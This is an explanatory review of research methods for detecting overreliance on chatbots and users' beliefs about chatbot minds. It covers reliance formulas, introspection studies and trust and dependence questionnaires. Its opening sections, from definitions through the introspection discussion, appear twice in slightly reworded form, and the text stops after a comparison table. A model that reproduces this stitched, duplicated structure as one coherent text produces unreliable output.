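# Interviews, think-aloud studies and questionnaires for detecting overreliance on chatbots and beliefs about their minds

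## What is being diagnosed, and what people can report about it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and people use them for facts, code, travel plans, medical questions and advice about their lives. Users can go wrong by acting on a false answer or by handing over a decision they meant to make themselves. Some also come to believe that the chatbot understands them, has feelings or is conscious. Researchers can look for all of this in stored conversations, but much of what they are looking for never appears there. They therefore also use questionnaires, interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. How informative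 the answers are depends on what the researcher is looking for and what people can know about themselves.

### Reliance, trust and dependence

Overreliance means accepting or acting on a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or relying on the chatbot more than its abilities warrant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole in it. Because overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, that programmer has overrelied whatever they thought of the tool. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

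Trust is an attitude towards the system that may or may not lead to reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that deadlines, workload and curiosity also lead people to rely on a system. A student with ten minutes left may paste in an answer they don't trust, and a lawyer who trusts the chatbot may still look up every citation. A high trust score therefore doesn't establish that someone relies too much on a chatbot.

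*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. People with more general trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out over the six questions, so trust had no detectable relation to overall accuracy. If the chatbot had given only correct answers, trust would have seemed purely beneficial.

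Dependence is feeling a need for the chatbot, or unease without it, whether or not its answers are right. Researchers use the vocabulary differently. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, use "overdependence" to mean using AI more often than necessary and letting it replace one's own judgement, which is more a habit than a feeling. It is therefore safer to compare studies by what they measured than by the terms they used.

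### Counting the wrong answers people accept

Where somebody knows which answers are wrong, the arithmetic is simple:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = correct answers rejected ÷ correct answers shown

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 20 answers, 8 of them wrong. The user accepts 6 of the wrong answers and rejects 1 of the 12 correct ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
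|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is correct | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The overreliance rate is 6/8, or 75%, and the underreliance rate is 1/12, or about 8%. Both are needed, because a user can bring the underreliance rate to zero by accepting every answer, or the overreliance rate to zero by rejecting every answer. We learn very little from the plain acceptance rate, here 17 out of 20, because 85% would be about right for a chatbot that gave 17 correct answers.

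The 75% figure describes how the user responds to errors, not how often the user encounters errors. This user accepted 6 errors in 20 answers. With the same habits and a chatbot that was wrong once in a hundred answers, they would accept, on average, fewer than one error per hundred answers.

Researchers usually supply the errors themselves so that they know which answers are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give false information. They planted eleven errors for a summary of a scientific article and twenty for a trip to Copenhagen. The score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. This is nearly the formula above, except that it counts all the errors planted, including any the participant was never shown.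 A participant who never asked about museums could not be misled by a false museum price, and so might score well without having caught anything.

"Accepted" hides a difficulty too. A user who would have given the same wrong answer unaided agrees with the chatbot without relying on it. One remedy is to collect the user's own answer first, then show the chatbot's, and count how often the user switches. For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

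weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (chatbot's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, sees the chatbot's answer of 80 and settles on 70 has moved 30 of the 40 points towards it, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. Measuring this way is somewhat unrealistic, since few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

The formula also seems to give the wrong result in a case that Passi and colleagues take from earlier work by Fok and Weld. A person is right 60% of the time on some task, and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, which happens to be one of its rare mistakes. The formula counts this as overreliance, although accepting the answer was the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would instead judge the user's strategy by asking whether the AI could be expected to do better than the user. That seems the better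 standard for a very accurate system, but it requires knowing what the user expected and why, which final answers don't show. Liu and colleagues likewise point out that scores based on outcomes cannot distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

The formula doesn't work for personal advice. If someone asks whether to leave a partner or change career, nobody has an answer key, so there is no count of "wrong answers shown" to divide by. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, namely whether the user reached their goal and how they are doing afterwards. Overreliance would then mean relying on the chatbot and not getting the result one wanted. Researchers can measure this, but good advice can turn out badly, and the results of a career change may take years to appear. The delegation part of overreliance seems easier to assess here, because it depends on whether the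 user handed over a decision they had meant to keep. Researchers have to ask the user about this, since only the user knows what they meant to keep.

### Beliefs about the chatbot's mind

Mental-state attribution means saying or implying that a chatbot thinks, intends, feels or is conscious. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing any human-like property to something non-human. Mind perception is the psychological process by which people attribute mental capacities to anything, including other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes two dimensions that psychologists often use to organize these capacities. Agency covers planning, self-control and communication, and experience covers pain, pleasure and other feelings. A person can attribute a great deal of one to a chatbot and none of the other.

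These terms leave open whether the attribution is correct. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates whether a system is conscious from whether, and on what basis, people ascribe consciousness to it. A researcher can study the second question without taking a position on the first. People can also talk as if a system has a mind without believing that it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had neither.

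The best direct test suggests that people who think a chatbot is conscious are no more likely to believe what it tells them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for twenty other mental states. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. The advice came from earlier human participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted them, participants switched in 58% of cases.

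People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often. The correlation between attributed consciousness and taking advice was slightly negative (−0.10), and there was strong statistical evidence against a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent did take more advice, while those who attributed more feeling to it took a little less.

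This study pooled good advice with bad, so it measured reliance rather than overreliance. It also used trivia questions, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that a belief that the chatbot has feelings might matter much more when the advice is about a marriage. Beliefs about a chatbot's mind may therefore contribute to overreliance in some settings, but *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which is concerned with this danger among people with mental illness, describes the direct evidence as limited. Overreliance and beliefs about a chatbot's mind are best diagnosed separately, because a user can think the chatbot is a mere machine and copy out everything it produces, or think it is conscious and check every line.

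### Three ways of asking

A questionnaire asks everyone the same fixed questions, usually with answers on a numbered scale, which makes it good for comparing people, groups or dates. It can also measure attitudes that don't show up in a conversation. For example, in the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated after each question how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. That rating was among the strongest predictors of whether they accepted the chatbot's answer.

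In a think-aloud session, people voice their thoughts while they do a task, or afterwards with a recording or transcript to remind them. Their comments show what they were thinking between the chatbot's reply and their next action, where a log shows only a gap. Liu and colleagues found that some heavily overreliant users sat idle for a long time, then typed and deleted text before sending the chatbot a question. The researchers interpreted this as hesitation, which is plausible, but a silent pause could equally be careful reading or a phone call. If a user mutters "that can't be right" during the pause and then accepts the answer anyway, the researcher can tell that the user was hesitating.

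Most interviews in this field are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a fixed list of topics but chooses follow-up questions freely. They can cover months of use, and the interviewer can find out what people mean by their own words. One participant in a study by Yazan and colleagues wrote, in reply to an open question, that they used ChatGPT all day and so "kind of blindly trust it". An interviewer could ask whether that trust extends to medicine doses as well as recipes, and what happened the last time ChatGPT was wrong. Interviews are also the natural place to ask which decisions someone meant to keep for themselves.

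### What people can know about their own judgements

All three methods assume that people can tell us something true about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson's classic critique, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, people explain their actions by inferring a plausible cause. Their explanations are correct only when the real cause happens to be plausible and noticeable, and wrong explanations feel no different to them from correct ones.

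In their best-known demonstration, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment, in which people judged a person from a written file and then said how much various facts had influenced them. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how much such facts would influence someone. For judgements of likeability, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.89, but the judges' answers had no positive relation to the real influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's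 guess.

The main reply is that this asks people for the wrong thing. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report what they were attending to, and that false reports arise when researchers ask for information people never attended to and so have to infer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, which is different from knowledge of the deciding itself. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, allowing that people know what they are attending to at a given moment and know more than an observer does about their own emotions and plans.

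Newer evidence also suggests that they were too pessimistic. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of the plot, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average for homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also passed the outsider test, since they did better than paid observers who had seen all their choices. But every attribute was labelled on the screen, so the studies didn't test whether people can report an unlabelled influence such as the position of a stocking.

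People can report some of the ways a chatbot influences them but not others. They notice whether an answer matched a search result, and can report it. A friendly tone is more like the position of the stockings. In the quiz experiment, some participants used a warm chatbot with emojis and others used a neutral one. With the other measured factors held constant, the warm version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Afterwards, Yazan and colleagues asked everyone, "How did you decide whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers?" Only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned warmth, and 4 of those held it against the chatbot, although all 199 had rated its warmth shortly before. The statistical evidence for the effect of warmth was not strong (p = 0.03), and I would not rest much on it alone, but the pattern is what Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

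## What is being diagnosed, and what people can report about it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and people use them for facts, code, travel plans, medical questions and personal advice. Users can go wrong by acting on a false answer or by handing over a decision they meant to make themselves. Some also come to believe that the chatbot understands them, has feelings or is conscious. Researchers can look for all this in stored conversations, but users never type much of what researchers want to know. Researchers therefore ask them, using questionnaires, interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. How reliable the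 answers are depends on what the researcher is looking for and on what people can know about themselves.

### Reliance, trust and dependence

Overreliance means accepting or acting on a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or beyond what the system's abilities warrant. It is a behavior rather than a feeling. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. That programmer has overrelied, whatever they thought of the tool. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

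Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it may or may not lead to reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time, to reduce their workload or out of curiosity. A student with ten minutes left may paste in an answer they don't trust, and a lawyer who trusts the chatbot may still look up every citation. A high trust score therefore doesn't show that someone is overreliant.

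In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six quiz questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. People with higher general trust in chatbots did better where the chatbot was right and worse where it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust had no detectable relation to accuracy over all six questions. If the chatbot had given only correct answers, the experiment would have shown only that trust was associated with higher accuracy.

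Dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot, or feeling uneasy without it, whether or not its answers are right. Researchers have not agreed on terms. Ibrahim and colleagues call it "overdependence" when people use AI more often than necessary and let it replace their own judgement, which describes a habit more than a feeling. It is therefore safer to compare studies by what they measured than by the terms they used.

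### Counting the wrong answers people accept

Where somebody knows which answers are wrong, the arithmetic is simple:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = correct answers rejected ÷ correct answers shown

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 20 answers, 8 of them wrong. The user accepts 6 of the wrong answers and rejects 1 of the 12 correct ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
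|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is correct | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The overreliance rate is 6/8, or 75%, and the underreliance rate is 1/12, or about 8%. A study needs both, because a user who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero but an underreliance rate of 100%, and the reverse is true for a user who accepts every answer. The acceptance rate, here 17 out of 20, or 85%, means very little by itself, because it would be about right if 17 of the chatbot's answers had been correct.

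The 75% figure describes how the user responds to errors, not how often they encounter them. This user accepted 6 errors in 20 answers. With the same habits and a chatbot that was wrong once in a hundred answers, they would accept fewer than one error per hundred answers.

Researchers often plant errors themselves so that they know which answers are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give false information. They planted eleven errors in a task about summarizing a scientific article and twenty in one about a trip to Copenhagen. On these two tasks, the score was the number of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text, divided by the number planted. This is nearly the formula above, except that it counts all the errors planted,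 including any the participant was never shown. For example, a participant who never asked about museums could not be misled by a false museum price, and so might score well without having caught any errors.

"Accepted" hides a difficulty too. A user who would have given the same wrong answer unaided agrees with the chatbot without relying on it. One remedy is to collect the user's own answer first, then show the chatbot's, and count how often the user switches. For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

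weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (chatbot's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, sees the chatbot's answer of 80 and settles on 70 has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the chatbot's answer, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. The procedure is somewhat unrealistic, since few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

The formula also seems to misclassify one case, which Passi and colleagues take from earlier work by Fok and Weld. A person is right 60% of the time on some task, and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer on one of the rare occasions when it is wrong. The formula counts this as overreliance, although accepting was plainly the sensible policy. The alternative is to judge the user's strategy by asking whether the AI could be expected to do better than the user. That seems the better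 standard for a very accurate system, but it requires knowing what the user expected and why, which final answers don't show. Liu and colleagues likewise object that scores based on outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

The formula doesn't work for personal advice. Nobody has an answer key for whether someone should leave a partner or change career, so there is no number of "wrong answers shown" to divide by. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking instead at whether users reached their goals and how they are doing afterwards. Overreliance would then mean relying on the chatbot and not getting the result one wanted. Researchers can measure this, but good advice can turn out badly, and the results of a career change may take years to appear. The delegation part of overreliance looks easier to assess here. Researchers have to ask users whether they handed over a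 decision they had meant to keep, because only the users know what they meant to keep.

### Beliefs about the chatbot's mind

Mental-state attribution means saying or implying that a chatbot thinks, intends, feels or is conscious. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human-like properties of any kind to non-human things. Mind perception is the psychological process by which people attribute mental capacities to anything, including other people. Researchers often arrange these capacities along two dimensions, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues describe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Agency covers planning, self-control and communication, while experience covers pain, pleasure and other feelings. A person can attribute a lot of agency to a chatbot and no experience, or the reverse.

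All of these terms leave open whether the attribution is correct. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from whether, and on what basis, people ascribe consciousness to it. A researcher can study people's ascriptions without taking a position on whether the chatbot is conscious. People can also talk as if a chatbot has a mind without believing that it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that they acknowledged did not have them.

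A direct test suggests that people who think a chatbot is conscious are not more likely to believe what it tells them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for twenty other mental states. The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their minds. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted their answer, they switched in 58% of cases.

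People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not switch more often, even though they said they trusted it more in general. The correlation between attributed consciousness and switching was slightly negative (−0.10), with strong statistical evidence against a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, and those who credited it with more feeling took a little less.

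This study measured reliance, not overreliance, because it pooled good advice with bad. It also used trivia questions, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that a belief that the chatbot has feelings might matter much more when the advice is about a relationship. So a belief about a chatbot's mind may contribute to overreliance in some settings. But even *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which treats the danger of chatbots in mental illness as serious, describes the direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to a chatbot's influence as limited. Since a user can think the chatbot is a mere machine and still copy out everything it produces, or think it is conscious and still check every line, it makes sense to diagnose the belief and the overreliance separately.

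### Three ways of asking

In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same fixed questions, usually on a numbered scale, which makes it well suited to comparing people, groups or dates. Questionnaires can also measure attitudes that don't show up in a conversation. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz experiment, for example, participants rated after each question how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. That rating was among the strongest predictors of whether they accepted the chatbot's answer.

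In a think-aloud session, people voice their thoughts while they do a task, or afterwards with a recording or transcript to remind them. Their comments show what they were thinking between the chatbot's reply and their next action, which a log doesn't record. Liu and colleagues found that some heavily overreliant users sat idle for a long time, then typed and deleted text before sending the chatbot a question. The researchers interpreted this as hesitation, which is plausible, but a silent pause could equally be careful reading or a phone call. If a user mutters "that can't be right" before accepting the answer, a researcher can tell that the user doubted it.

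In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer covers a fixed list of topics but chooses follow-up questions freely. Interviews can cover months of use, and the interviewer can ask what people mean by the words they use. One participant in a study by Yazan and colleagues wrote, in reply to an open question, that they used ChatGPT all day and so "kind of blindly trust it". An interviewer could ask whether that applies to medicine doses as well as recipes, and what happened the last time it was wrong. Interviews are also well suited to asking which decisions someone meant to keep making themselves.

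### What people can know about their own judgements

All three methods assume that people can say something true about what goes on in their heads. In the classic challenge to this assumption, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. People readily explain why they did something, but on their account they do so by inferring a plausible cause. The explanation is right only when the real cause happens to be plausible and noticeable, and a wrong explanation feels no different to the person giving it.

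In their best-known demonstration, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to wonder whether they had misheard the question.

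In another experiment, people judged a person from a written file and said how much various facts had influenced them. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how much such facts would influence someone. For judgements of how likeable the person was, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.89, but the judges' answers had no positive relation to the real influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

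The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson is that they asked people for the wrong thing. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they were attending to, and that false reports arise when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, so that they have to infer it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, which is different from knowledge of the deciding itself. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, allowing that people know what they are attending to at a given moment and know more than an observer does about their own emotions and plans.

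Newer evidence also suggests that they were too pessimistic. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of the plot, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they pass the outsider test. But every attribute was labelled on the screen, so the studies did not test whether people can report unlabelled influences, such as the position of a stocking.

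People can notice and report whether a chatbot's answer matched a search result. A friendly tone is more like the position of the stockings, which affected people's choices without their reporting it. In the quiz experiment, some participants used a warm chatbot with emojis and others used a neutral one. With the other measured factors held constant, the warm version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Afterwards, Yazan and colleagues asked everyone, "How did you decide whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers?" Only 7 of the 199 mentioned warmth, and 4 of those held it against the chatbot, although everyone had rated its warmth shortly before. The evidence for the effect is fairly weak (p = 0.03, with no clear drop in accuracy), but the pattern is what Nisbett and Wilson would predict. It suggests asking users what they looked at and whether they checked the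 answers, and treating their explanations of why they were convinced as hypotheses.

### Four sources of error

Other errors have nothing to do with the limits of introspection, and they can turn up in any of the three methods.

The most obvious problem with self-reports is faulty recall. People forget what happened and fill the gap with what usually happens or what makes sense. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations of their behavior to become more stereotyped as more time passed. A user asked how often they checked a chatbot's answers last month probably answers based on how careful they think they are.

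Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. It should lead chatbot users to overreport checking answers and underreport copying them, and it may lead them to deny believing that the chatbot has feelings if they fear this will sound foolish. Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages participants opened, instead of asking them, partly because some might choose not to say.

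Participants also guess the study's purpose from cues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and then respond as they think the researcher wants, or occasionally do the opposite. These cues can affect what people do as well as what they say. Liu and colleagues told participants to do the tasks with the chatbot and warned that their pay might fall if they did not engage seriously, so some of the copying may have been obedience to the experimenter.

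Some people agree with whatever the researcher puts to them, a habit called acquiescence. The same person may tick "agree" for both "the chatbot understands me" and "the chatbot only processes text". Leading questions cause a similar problem in interviews. People who would never have raised the idea themselves will say yes when asked, "Did you feel that it cared about you?"

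## Measuring trust and dependence with questionnaires

Researchers who want to measure how much people trust a chatbot, or feel they need it, usually use a questionnaire that others have already tested. This is generally better than writing new questions, because they can compare their results with other studies and they know something about how the items perform. But even in the most widely used questionnaires, the name can be misleading about what the items cover, and the standard way of adding up the answers is sometimes wrong.

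### A trust scale from automation research

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) describe it as by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. They also cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

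Since the original statements are about automation, researchers who study AI tend to reword them, for instance by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". By another estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications make changes like this, and few retest the scale afterwards. Rewording can affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

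Researchers also differ in how they score the answers. Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation between ratings of trust and distrust (−0.95 to −0.96) and concluded that they were opposite ends of a single dimension. Researchers who accept this reverse the distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve answers into one trust score. Others leave the distrust answers as they are and calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

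To find out which is right, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. When the chatbot worked well, it answered simple questions correctly, and when it failed, it claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5000. After each video, participants filled in the scale, which was unchanged except that "AI" replaced "system".

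### One factor or two

People's answers to different items on a questionnaire tend to be correlated. Somebody who finds a chatbot dependable will probably also feel confident in it. Factor analysis explains these correlations by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, influence the answers. If the trust scale has one factor, a person's level of trust accounts for all twelve answers, apart from random noise and the quirks of particular items. The researcher calculates the correlations that a single factor would produce and compares them with those in the data.

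Three common measures of how well the two match are the CFI, which compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, the SRMR, which is the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, and the RMSEA, which measures misfit with an allowance for the model's complexity. Scharowski and colleagues got these results:

| | Standard | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
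| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The single-factor model fails all three standards. The model with separate factors for trust and distrust fits much better, but it still misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin, so it may not be the right model.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, we would also expect the two to correlate equally strongly with people's moods, in opposite directions. Instead, positive feelings while watching the video correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), and negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32).

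Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the distrust items may group into a second factor partly because of how they are worded. All of them are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or handle differently. Researchers could check this by adding items that express a lack of trust without expressing distrust, such as "I am not confident in the AI", and seeing which group they join. Scharowski and colleagues still think the two-factor reading is justified, because theories of trust between people had already separated trust from distrust.

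They advise averaging the five distrust items without reversing them, averaging the seven trust items separately, and never combining the two averages. A combined score could hide the difference between two hypothetical users. A long-time user trusts a chatbot to draft emails but distrusts it on references, and answers 6 to every item on the scale. A newcomer has no strong opinion yet, and answers 3 to every trust item and 2 to every distrust item.

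long-time user: (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.33

newcomer: (7 × 3 + 5 × 6) ÷ 12 = 4.25

On the single score, these two people look almost the same, slightly above the middle of the scale. On separate scores, one gets 6 and 6 and the other gets 3 and 2. However, a person who agrees with any statement would also get 6 and 6. To tell this habit apart from real ambivalence, a researcher would have to ask the person what they trust the chatbot with and what they don't.

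The long-time user's answers also depend on which task they have in mind. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 1,156 empirical articles and stressed that trust always has a goal and a context. In their example, someone trusts an AI health coach to help lower their cholesterol but not to give dating advice. It therefore seems wise to name the task in the instructions ("Thinking of the travel plan you have just made with the chatbot...") and keep the wording of the items unchanged.

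The scale clearly distinguished the good chatbot from the bad one in the videos. Average trust was 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for the one that didn't, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. But viewers already knew the answers to questions such as the colour of the sky. Overreliance mostly involves errors that users don't notice, which give them no reason to lower their ratings. The experiment shows that the scale picks up people's reactions to failures they can see, and it was not meant to show whether their trust is deserved.

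*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents a newer alternative specifically for chatbots, an eight-item scale called the PT-LLM-8. People rate the chatbot they use most from 0 to 10 on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics, transparency and accountability, which gives a total between 0 and 80. The drawback for studying overreliance is that only the truthfulness item is about whether the information is accurate. A user who believes every answer but worries about privacy and fairness could easily get a lower total than a more sceptical user with no such worries, so the truthfulness score is worth reporting separately.

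### Internal consistency

Papers on questionnaires nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different items agree. For items with similar spread it is approximately

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Researchers usually regard 0.70 as acceptable and 0.80 as good. The trust items in the video experiment reached 0.94 and the distrust items 0.88.

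Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with how strongly they correlate. Six items with an average correlation of 0.47 give an alpha of 0.84, and twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.91. Alpha also rises if the items repeat each other, so six rewordings of "I like ChatGPT" would have an alpha close to 1 but measure very little. A high alpha doesn't show that there is only one factor, or that the items measure what the scale is named for.

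### A dependence scale for chatbots

The best-documented dependence scale made for chatbots is the LLM-D12 (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). Respondents answer about the large language model (LLM) they use most often. The scale has two six-item parts. Instrumental dependency covers reliance on the chatbot for tasks and decisions, with items such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". Relationship dependency covers treating the chatbot as company, with items such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion", which people can endorse without believing that the chatbot has a mind.

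People answer from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), with no middle option, so everyone has to lean towards agreement or disagreement. The researcher reverses the score for one relationship item, which begins "I use it solely as a tool", by subtracting the answer from 7. Each part gives a score from 6 to 36. The published instructions also allow a total from 12 to 72, but the two parts are different enough that the total is hard to interpret. Somebody who consults a chatbot about every purchase and somebody who talks to it because they are lonely could both score 42.

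Yankouskaya and colleagues tested 26 draft items on people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 526 of them. They first checked whether people with more dependence overall also gave higher answers to each item. Seven items, all reverse-worded, failed this check. The researchers then used half the sample to find the factors and drop more items, and the other half to test the result. Two factors fitted much better than one, and alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental part and 0.91 for the relationship part.

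The alpha for the relationship factor is probably a little too high. Two of the six items begin with "It helps me feel less alone", and these two are the most closely tied to the factor. People who agree with one will nearly always agree with the other, which raises alpha without adding much information.

Losing so many reverse-worded items also weakens a standard protection against people who agree with everything. The final scale has just one such item, in the relationship part. Someone who ticks "agree" (5) for every item scores 30 out of 36 for instrumental dependency and 27 out of 36 for relationship dependency. They would look heavily dependent, although they may only have wanted to finish the survey. Researchers using the scale should include attention checks, as its developers did, and look for people who gave the same answer throughout.

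### What happened in translation

Research teams have since translated the scale into several languages. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) describe the Turkish version. Two people translated the items, a third translated them back into English without having seen the original, and ten specialists compared the results. The team then tested this version on 387 people. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested the Spanish version on 386 people living in Spain.

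| | British | Turkish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| CFI | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.91 |
| RMSEA | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| SRMR | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| Alpha, instrumental | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Alpha, relationship | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Average instrumental score | 21.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |

(The average scores are the sums of the published item averages.)

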